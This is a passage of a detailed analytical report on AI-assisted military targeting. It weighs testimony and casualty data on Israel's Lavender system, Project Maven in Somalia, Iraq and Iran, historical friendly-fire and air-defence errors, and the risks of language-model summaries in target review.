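A former military lawyer named Cox disagreed in a comment on the article. He had reviewed thousands of target files and had sometimes prevented mistakes that would have killed civilians, but he said that lawyers cannot review every file in large-scale combat and that doctrine does not require it. He also thought that intelligence and operations staff protect civilians better when they work together. He is persuasive on these points, and 17 minutes would be a reasonable time for a legal check. But a lawyer who receives a name, a score and an address usually cannot determine whether the man is a militant any better than the analyst can.

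### Model error, hasty review and permissive limits

The testimony supports three explanations for civilian deaths, each with a different remedy. The software may have marked the wrong people, reviewers may have failed to catch its mistakes, or commanders may have allowed attacks they expected to kill many civilians even when the target was correct.

The evidence for the third is the strongest. Five sources told +972 Magazine that target files for private homes include the number of civilians an attack is likely to kill. One said that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file listed five or fewer likely civilian deaths. A security official said that in earlier operations such a home was approved as a target only if a senior commander lived there. For the war that began in 2023, two of the Lavender sources said that the army allowed 15 or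 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and sources spoke of hundreds for a top commander.

The New York Times later reached a similar figure from different evidence, after examining dozens of military records and interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. It traced the change to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, which let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths when approving attacks on low-ranking fighters. The Washington Post also reported that the army had raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept.

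An invented example shows how much such a limit can matter. Suppose the army attacks 1,000 marked men, 10 per cent of whom are not militants. Suppose also that a strike on a home kills five other people on average, while strikes elsewhere kill an average of one other person for every two strikes.

| | Strikes | Militants killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect software, strikes on homes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
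| 10% wrong, reviewers catch none | 1,000 | 900 | 5,100 |
| 10% wrong, reviewers catch all | 900 | 900 | 4,500 |
| 10% wrong, reviewers catch none, strikes away from home | 1,000 | 900 | 600 |

With these numbers, perfect reviewers would save 600 civilians, and a rule against striking men at home would save 4,500. The army would probably have missed many of the men if it had waited for them to go out, so the rule would also have had a military disadvantage. The figure of five deaths per strike is an assumption. Rehak estimates minimum deaths by multiplying the reported limits by the number of targets. This is a mistake, because a limit of 20 is the most deaths an officer may accept, not the number each strike kills.

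Kahn and colleagues, who ran the experiment with West Point cadets, think that the account of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong and that the rules commanders set mainly explain the outcome. The second claim has good support, including from people far more critical of Israel. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine that how the army uses the systems depends on "human decisions", and the technology writer Brian Merchant said that the problem is what AI lets militaries do.

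Their doubt about the 20 seconds is reasonable because the claim rests on one officer, but "probably wrong" seems too strong. A member of the targets division and a former intelligence officer described similarly quick checks on Habsora's suggestions. Another source said the army sometimes saved time by attacking after locating a target only roughly by phone. Hasty review and permissive limits can also make each other worse. Allowing up to 20 deaths per junior militant has a much greater effect when software supplies thousands of names and addresses than when the army knows only a few dozen.

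The limits themselves may rely on software. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) lists, alongside the three systems described here, a digital tool that estimates how many civilians are in an area before an attack, and concludes that all four use faulty data and inexact approximations. If the tool counts eight people in a building where 30 displaced relatives are sheltering, an officer can approve a strike under a limit of 20 and kill more than 20 people.

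The military accepts that commanders worked with numerical thresholds, but says that these determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive. American forces also send riskier strikes to more senior commanders, so a threshold does not in itself authorise killing up to that number. If officers weighed each case, they should have refused a fair number of attacks on junior militants that fell below the limit, whereas they would have refused hardly any if "Collateral Damage 5" worked as the insider described. The military has not published how many they refused.

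### Anonymous officers and an interested army

The insiders had first-hand knowledge and were admitting to things that could get them prosecuted, so they are less likely to have invented their accounts. After *NAZA* appeared, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu demanded the prosecution of those who had spoken. But outsiders cannot question them, most of their accounts reached the public through one journalist, and an analyst may not know what happened to a file after passing it on. The military also says that intelligence staff often saw only the early planning and could mistake a preliminary estimate for a final decision. The military knows far more than any single witness, but it also has the most to lose if the insiders' accounts are true.

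*NAZA*, which won the special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026, shows both problems. One participant said commanders had approved risking 500 civilian deaths to kill one target. The military denies planning, approving or carrying out any strike with an expected toll near that. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* argues that the film supports the figure with only this one interview, and that the directors did not ask the military to respond before release. It adds that the 24 interviewees discuss different subjects, so their number does not confirm any single claim. The directors say they checked testimony against classified documents, interviewed more than 100 people familiar with the systems, and spoke to people who had taken part in final approvals.

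The military's first response was also weak. Jewish News reports in *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes anger in Israel* that the military's spokesman, Brigadier General Effie Defrin, rejected the allegations on the basis of the promotional material and asked to see the whole film. The film adds more about phone tracking and casualty limits than about how long anyone spent checking a target.

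The army could settle much of the dispute, without naming anyone, by publishing a table of review times for October and November 2023 and the share of files that analysts rejected. Targeting software normally records when a user opens a file and when they approve it, so the table would show whether 20 seconds was usual or one officer's bad habit. An independent investigator could also draw a new random sample of marked people and check who they were. Neither the table nor the results of such a check have been published.

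Official inquiries have added little. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını* summarises a later +972 article, which reports that by August 2026 the military had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had stood trial. TRT is Turkey's state broadcaster and strongly hostile to Israel, so the summary needs some caution. It also repeats the claim that when a strike killed someone the software had marked, the army automatically recorded that person as a "terrorist". If so, a rescue worker killed after Lavender scored them too highly would appear in the army's records as a correct identification.

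## Accident inquiries and civilian casualty records

After an accident, investigators can sometimes compare what operators saw on their screens with what they believed and did. No such comparison is public for the strikes that Israeli officers have described. Inquiries can show how a check fails but not how often, because they begin only when something has gone wrong. They do not cover cases where the check worked, such as when an analyst correctly declined to identify a lorry carrying pipes as a launcher.

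The two best-documented failures involve air-defence systems that used rules engineers had written by hand rather than machine learning. Their operators nevertheless faced much the same problems as a reviewer of Maven's labels.

### The Vincennes and a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Writers often cite the case as an example of people overriding a machine that was right. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

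In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, points out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew had to do that, and they misread Aegis's accurate data on the plane's movements.

The mistake began when a crewman picked up a radio code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. Aircraft send such codes in reply to a ship's signals. His device received replies from a set distance, which he had to change by hand as the airliner moved. He had first set it to the distance of Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters and airliners shared, so the code may have come from another aircraft there. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else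 questioned the label.

The captain of the USS Vincennes received correct altitudes until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crewman reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. Three others agreed, although it is unclear whether they had reached that view independently. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, the captain decided to fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the crew also believed the plane was flying at a fighter's speed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, blamed stress and thought crew members had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected.

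Crowe thought none of these errors decisive, because the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, the plane did not answer warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes. He was right that a correct altitude would not have proved the plane harmless. But the crew of the frigate USS Sides, which was outside the gun battle, tracked the same plane and correctly judged it non-hostile seconds before the launch, as the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* recounts.

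Crowe's remedies dealt with the people and the display more than the radar. He wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just before firing, such as a report that an aircraft was descending. He also suggested putting the word "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. A single word is hard to misread, and it would spare the crew from comparing successive numbers under fire, when they can get the direction wrong.

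Investigators know that the plane was climbing because the ship recorded its own data. Four of the ship's crew had thought the plane was descending, and Crowe had first told the public that it was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists how Fogarty's report corrected each of these points. Without the ship's data, the official account would probably have continued to say that the plane was descending.

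### Patriot crews who trusted the software

The think tank CNAS (2017) describes how American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. In both cases, the system misidentified the aircraft and people accepted its classification. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

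The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained its crews to engage early, but British investigators concluded that if this crew had waited, the aircraft's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and operators had learned to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to check each track. But in 30 days of war, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With 60 batteries deployed, Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur at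 some point. The NSA's search for couriers had the same difficulty with base rates.

According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18 per cent of engagements hit friendly aircraft, which fits two out of eleven. The same two losses amount to one in 20,500 friendly sorties. The 18 per cent figure is more useful for judging human review because it measures how often a decision to fire was wrong.

Trusting the software also had benefits, since none of the nine missiles caused any damage and slower checks might have let one through. The Defense Science Board still recommended more operator control, but that would have required retraining. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft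 had "atrophied", a problem Bainbridge had warned of in 1983.

A learned classifier would make an accident like Patriot's harder to investigate, because nobody could look up the rule behind its mistake. The other problems with Patriot also apply to systems like Maven, including the rarity of real targets and the lack of a second source of information. Patriot's links to other radars were so poor that the Defense Science Board said a battery could be "very much alone".

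### Eight hours of video in Kabul

A drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that people can badly misread video even when they have plenty of time. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had attacked the city's airport, and American analysts were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they expected Islamic State to use in another attack. They followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the suspected explosives in his car were probably containers of water. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

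Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no breach of the law of war. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias. Each of Ahmadi's stops looked suspicious to people who already believed he was a bomber. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to question the identification.

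The analysts had eight hours, far longer than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described, and they were still wrong. More time helps reviewers only if they use it to look for evidence against the label.

The Kabul strike shows that people can make this kind of mistake without a machine's label to mislead them, but it doesn't show how often they do. Airwars (2022) reports that the Pentagon accepted responsibility for 12 civilian deaths in 2021, all in Afghanistan, and the Kabul strike presumably accounts for ten of them. To calculate an error rate, one would also need the number of vehicles that analysts watched that year and correctly decided not to strike.

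Human error can also occur when staff follow approved procedures. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation of an April 2018 drone strike in Somalia. Investigators acknowledged that the strike had killed a woman and a child but found that staff had followed standard procedures. An analyst who had watched live drone video for American strikes in Somalia told The Intercept, "We didn't have all the information." Maven had reached Somalia four months before the strike. Whether it played any part is unknown, so the error may not have been solely human.

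### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press. American helicopters fired on their vehicle, killing both friends and blowing off Barakat's right arm.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, reports, citing Manson's book on Maven, that most American surveillance was focused on the compound and that Maven detected the vehicle after people had missed it. The ground commander then called in the attack.

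The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After the American broadcaster NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If Manson's account is right, the detector worked as intended, because there was a vehicle. It could not identify the men inside as labourers. Somebody had to infer from other signs that they were a threat, and it is not publicly known what the commander looked at or for how long. Without the alert, the vehicle might well have driven on. The same alert could have saved soldiers' lives if the vehicle had carried fighters. But when software finds more objects and people are no better at working out who is in them, the extra detections can lead to more wrongful deaths.

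### A student beside a parked car in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that month that Maven had helped find the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said.

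Reporters from Airwars and The Independent traced one of the dead, a 20-year-old student named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). His brother said he was standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit it. The Pentagon sent the family a condolence letter in January 2025 and later that year admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes.

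When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both statements can be true only if "no indication" means that nobody recorded whether AI was used. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that none of them has examined the technology used to choose the target. Investigators can therefore establish where a bomb landed without finding out whether software suggested the target.

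Even a complete record might not show that Maven was at fault. Al-Rawi was apparently not the target. The label on the car may have been correct, and the failure may have come later, when nobody noticed him standing beside it. If he was a chance passer-by, the collateral damage estimate would not have included him. Airwars notes that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, but that does not show that this car was mislabelled.

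Airwars describes the case as apparently the first in which any military has admitted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. The military has admitted the death but has not confirmed that AI helped select this target.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Casualty records cover every known strike in a period, which avoids one weakness of single cases. The Airwars and Intercept investigation compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the figures. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, also quotes the investigation's death toll for the later period, "a minimum of 79". The deaths per strike are calculated from these totals.

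| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but deaths per strike rose by about a third. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher toll per strike.

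The increase per strike is based on few cases. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk that a strike would harm civilians had stayed the same throughout, a gap at least this large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

The result also depends on which deaths researchers count. Airwars grades each claim by its evidence, and its *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, based on claims that American forces have confirmed or at least two credible sources support. The comparison has 104 deaths in four years, so it probably includes claims with weaker support. Including them is reasonable if researchers treated both periods alike, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019. A change in how thoroughly researchers looked for deaths could therefore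 be mistaken for a change in the number killed.

Attribution is also uncertain, because other countries carry out strikes in Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* describes how this makes it hard to tell even whether the American campaign was escalating in 2023.

Counts of civilian deaths omit other people killed by mistake. Shabibi mentions an American strike in September 2016 that killed up to 22 members of friendly forces. If the earlier period's count of 25 civilian deaths excludes them, that period could have had as many as 47 mistaken deaths, or 0.73 per strike. That is well above the later period's 0.52, although the later period may have had similar cases.

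A different choice of dates can reverse the trend. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports an older Airwars count of 276 strikes and ground operations in President Trump's first term, with at least 134 alleged civilian deaths, compared with 67 actions and at least 59 deaths under Presidents Bush and Obama. The minimum number of alleged deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. Changes of president do not coincide with Maven's arrival, so these figures do not contradict the comparison, but they show how much a few deadly incidents can affect an average.

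American officials have confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, far fewer than any of these counts. The military accepts a claim only if the evidence shows that it was more likely than not responsible. It rejected a claim about deaths near Jamaame in November 2025, and UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* reports that the military did not specify whether its staff had interviewed any witnesses. Five deaths are too few to compare one period with another, so only outsiders' counts can be used for that comparison.

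### Looser rules and more strikes

Maven was one of several changes in the American campaign. In March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where Obama's "near certainty" standard had applied until then. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) notes that the directive is unpublished and that strikes increased dramatically after it. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had commanded American special operations forces in Africa, said that the burden of proof had changed, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used more contractors, according to Bot Mutiny.

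Looser rules could by themselves raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. An officer who no longer needs near certainty will approve attacks that officers under the stricter rules would have refused, whether a person or a detector found the target.

The timing makes the comparison harder to interpret, but it also suggests a better one. The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under strict and loose rules. Amnesty counted 34 American strikes in 2017 after the declaration. Suppose that 34 of the 64 earlier strikes took place under the looser rules. The effect of Maven's arrival then looks completely different depending on how the 25 earlier deaths divide:

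| Invented division of the 25 earlier deaths | Deaths per strike, loose rules without Maven | Deaths per strike, loose rules after Maven arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 3 under strict rules, 22 under loose rules | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 15 under strict rules, 10 under loose rules | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The toll per strike after Maven arrived fell by a fifth with the first division and rose by more than three-quarters with the second. Airwars records incidents individually, so its researchers could probably calculate the real division. That would remove much of the effect of the March 2017 directive from the comparison, but not the effect of any later change in the war.

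The number of deaths per strike also cannot show whether Maven caused the increase in strikes. The Pentagon built Maven partly to find more targets faster. If it led to more strikes, then the 35 deaths that correspond to the larger number of strikes are partly its effect, even if each strike was as careful as before. Maven had no part in those deaths if the additional strikes resulted from the new rules and a busier war instead.

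Later figures suggest that policy strongly influences the number of strikes. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 48 American strikes in Somalia during Joe Biden's four-year presidency, when Maven was growing fast, and at least 207 between Trump's return in January 2025 and July 2026. Much of the increase came from support for one ground offensive against Islamic State in the north. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation of 884 air operations in those countries also linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm they may accept.

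It is also unclear how many of the 153 later strikes used Maven at all. The "after" period includes strikes from the weeks or months when special operators had disconnected the first version. First-generation models were often less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, so they could have done harm while they were running, but nobody has shown that they misled anyone in Somalia.

The investigation acknowledges most of this, naming the other causes and calling it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample of cases. Its headline nevertheless suggests cause and effect. Its more modest claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, is well supported. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's account of the response contains no figures to support that.

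### Records that could settle the question

To find out whether Maven raised or lowered civilian harm, researchers would need an entry for each strike with the following information:

- whether a model had flagged the object, with the model's version, label, confidence score and threshold;
- whether a person had already found the object without the software;
- who reviewed the flag, how long they took and what other evidence they opened;
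- which rules applied, how senior the approving officer was and how many civilian deaths the staff expected;
- who died, according to people who did not rely on the original identification.

The records would need to include most of the same information about targets that reviewers rejected. Otherwise they would omit cases where a reviewer correctly rejected a label, or where the software flagged civilians and somebody called off the attack. Investigators of a single disaster, such as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, would need these entries too.

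With such records, researchers could compare strikes in which staff used Maven with strikes in which they did not, in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Even then, a difference in harm might remain because staff had used the software mainly in harder cases. Maven also reached different bases at different times, so researchers could check whether harm changed at each base when the software arrived but stayed the same elsewhere.

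A force could learn more by running the detector on some of its video without showing analysts the output, then comparing what the software and the analysts found. This would show which civilians and real targets the software detects and people miss, without exposing anyone to an experimental strike.

Central Command's answers about al-Rawi suggest that it either does not keep the first of these entries or cannot link it to a particular strike. Even the cruder comparison by dates is becoming harder for outsiders. Long War Journal reports that US Africa Command no longer gives complete information after its strikes in Somalia, and that some announcements omit the location and any casualty assessment.

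## How chatbots entered targeting software and the public debate

In 2023, suppliers began adding large language models to the older targeting software. The public debate changed more abruptly than the software. By the spring of 2026, many people were discussing military targeting as something a chatbot does.

### A typed question and three ways to attack

In April 2023, Palantir published a video of its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to an organisation's data and tools. As CSIS points out, the scenario was invented and showed planned capabilities, so the video is evidence only of what Palantir wanted to build. It runs roughly as follows:

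1. An operator watching part of eastern Europe gets an alert that enemy equipment is gathering near friendly troops, and types a question about which unit it might be.
2. The assistant answers in prose that the pattern of equipment suggests an armoured unit.
3. The operator asks for a closer look. A drone films the area, and the software marks a tank in the video.
4. The operator asks for three ways to attack the tank. The assistant proposes an aircraft, long-range artillery or a ground team with anti-tank missiles.
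5. The operator sends the options to a commander for a decision, and the assistant helps to plan the details, such as the team's route.

A person types or approves something at every step, so a human is in the loop throughout. The operator can check the drone video as Maven's analysts already could, by looking at an image with a label on it. The answer about the armoured unit is harder to check because it is inferred from several detections, and the operator would need to know which ones. The commander also has less choice than it appears, because the operator asked for ways to attack and the assistant listed three, leaving out the option of watching for another hour.

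### Claude and the tools in Maven

In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would use AIP to bring Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to classified government networks. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on these networks, and Claude later powered Maven's language functions. The Pentagon may not have started using Claude until March 2025, the date Anthropic gives in a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A larger contract followed that July.

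Most of what outsiders know about the language tools in Maven comes from Palantir, and some of it describes examples rather than daily use:

| Function | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Analysing documents that a user uploads (Maven Threads) | Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed |
| Assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools (Maven Agent Studio) | The same documentation |
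| Building new functions on a language model without writing code (Maven Logic) | The same documentation |
| Searching the rules on sharing intelligence with allies | The same documentation |
| Answering questions about objects that other software has detected, and recommending next steps | Examples in a Palantir blog post of March 2026 |
| Proposing courses of action and helping to carry them out | The 2023 video, and a former official's description of what the models can do |

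The former official, Sean Batir, was chief technology officer for Maven at NGA until 2025. He told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from computer-vision models and find patterns over time. That could help a reviewer a great deal, since no single frame of video can show that a truck has driven to the same drilling site every morning for a month. But a pattern drawn from 4,000 detections depends on their labels, and nobody will check all of them.

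### Checking a paragraph instead of a box

An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the truck inside it, but checking a sentence requires finding the documents behind it and comparing the sentence with them. A language model generates text by repeatedly selecting a likely next word. Many systems first search the organisation's files and give the model relevant passages. This keeps the answer closer to the evidence, but the model can still produce a fluent sentence that none of the passages supports, an error engineers call a hallucination.

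Suppose an officer asks about the truck with the tubular load and receives a paragraph containing these four statements:

| Statement in the answer | What the files contain | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A rocket launcher is parked beside the warehouse | A classifier's label, "launcher", with a score of 0.87 | The uncertainty has disappeared |
| Radar traced rockets to this street | A radar track that ends somewhere in an area with six streets | The answer is more precise than its source |
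| No civilians are present | A patrol report whose entry for civilians is blank | Missing information has become a finding |
| The driver belongs to a rocket unit | Nothing | The model invented it |

The invented statement may be the easiest of the four to catch, because the officer will find no source for it. For the other three, the officer will find a real document and must read it closely enough to see that it does not support the sentence. The paragraph might also leave out an informant's note that the truck belongs to a drilling company. The screen would not show that omission, just as it shows no box around a launcher that a detector has missed.

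Small error rates add up in a long answer. If an answer contains 12 claims and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.98 to the power of 12, or about 78 per cent, so more than one such answer in five would contain a mistake. An officer who has three minutes and needs one minute to trace each claim can check only a quarter of them.

A language model could also improve review. An analyst could ask for all the evidence that the truck is *not* a launcher and get the informant's note in seconds, or get a rough translation of a message when the translator is away. Links from each sentence to its source would spare the analyst much of the searching. The experiments with cadets and with people playing drone operators tested only whether participants accepted or rejected a single recommendation, so the results offer little guidance on how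 well people check a model's paragraph.

During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, American forces nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

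According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials read the report more closely, realised that AI had produced its contents and stopped the operation. Human review caught the mistake, but only after the analyst and the commanders who first received the report had missed it. The report's format probably made the mistake harder to notice. NGA marks its automated products as machine-generated, but this one looked like any other report, so its readers had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied the central claim.

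The story comes from four unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, so the story is not evidence about Claude or Maven. The Maritime Executive adds that newer models are less likely to produce fabricated information. Fewer mistakes are helpful, but they can also lead readers to stop looking for them, as with more accurate detectors.

### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

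CSIS reports that an unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. People also quote the claim as a rise from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. No published test supports the speedup, and "targeting" could mean anything from drawing up a target list to firing.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System. That is roughly the gain the official had attributed to computer vision alone, although by the time of the war Maven also had Claude. The extra factor of five may be real without increasing the number of strikes, because a force has too few aircraft and missiles to hit every target its software can propose.

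Reviewers' workload depends more on how many targets are proposed than on how many are struck. If a proper check takes one person 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or 50 people each working a ten-hour shift. Checking 5,000 would take 250 people. If a force adopts the faster software but keeps only 50 reviewers, they will have six minutes per target.

### Who deserves the credit for the pace in Iran

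The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and within days the press was reporting that Claude had a role in planning the strikes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises the main reports, from the Guardian and the Washington Post. Both describe the Maven system with Claude as a part of it, though the headline mentions only Claude. The Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian wrote that it also recommended weapons, based on stocks and past performance, and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

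Locating targets and ranking weapons do not require a language model, and Maven has other components for both. The legal evaluation is the function most likely to have used one, because it works on text. It also raises a concern for human review, because a hurried commander could mistake a well-written paragraph about proportionality for a lawyer's opinion. There is no public information about how the function worked or whether any lawyer relied on it.

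Present evidence favours analysts who think the older platform and the organisation around it matter more than the language model. CSIS attributes Maven's value mainly to its detection models, its single map and its link between targets and weapons. The best-known result, in which about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000, dates from before Claude reached classified networks, though The Decoder cites it in an article about Claude. The 18th Airborne Corps had also spent years in exercises adapting its staff and software to each other, work that a new model cannot replace.

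Claude may still have contributed. Staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes, people involved in a Pentagon inquiry said in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Comparing a target file with a commander's written objectives is the kind of work language models do well, but nobody has said publicly which part of Maven made this comparison.

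Officials' statements could cause confusion. Admiral Cooper said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Iran's Mehr News Agency quoted an American senator as saying there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting at all, though she wanted to know for a fact.

The accounts of the campaign also revived an older worry about human reviewers. David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology who has watched demonstrations of military AI, told the Guardian that people who leave the thinking to a machine can feel detached from the consequences of a strike. He called this "cognitive off-loading". The effect is plausible and would apply to an older algorithm's ranked list as well as to a chatbot's summary.

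### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings.

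The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Officials involved in it, and other unnamed sources, have described a series of missed chances to correct the mistake:

- One intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, the Los Angeles Times reports.
- Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to The New York Times (2026).
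- Staff ignored repeated warnings in the target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that the reason was "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays.
- Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.
- No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of such specialists from ten people to one, and planners had chosen not to involve them.

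The inquiry began in March, and investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. Egypt Independent quotes an official who attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In September, the Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that month that it had found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The mission said that the school was clearly identifiable as a civilian building, and that the United States had struck it while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. It also said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike* quotes the mission's judgment that American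 forces had acted "recklessly".

The public evidence does not establish that AI chose the school. Officials involved in the inquiry say that some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, and that the school came out of Maven as one of the recommended targets for the first day. But the site was already classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, and that classification was wrong years before Maven had a language model. Nobody has produced evidence that Claude proposed the school or that a detection model mislabelled it.

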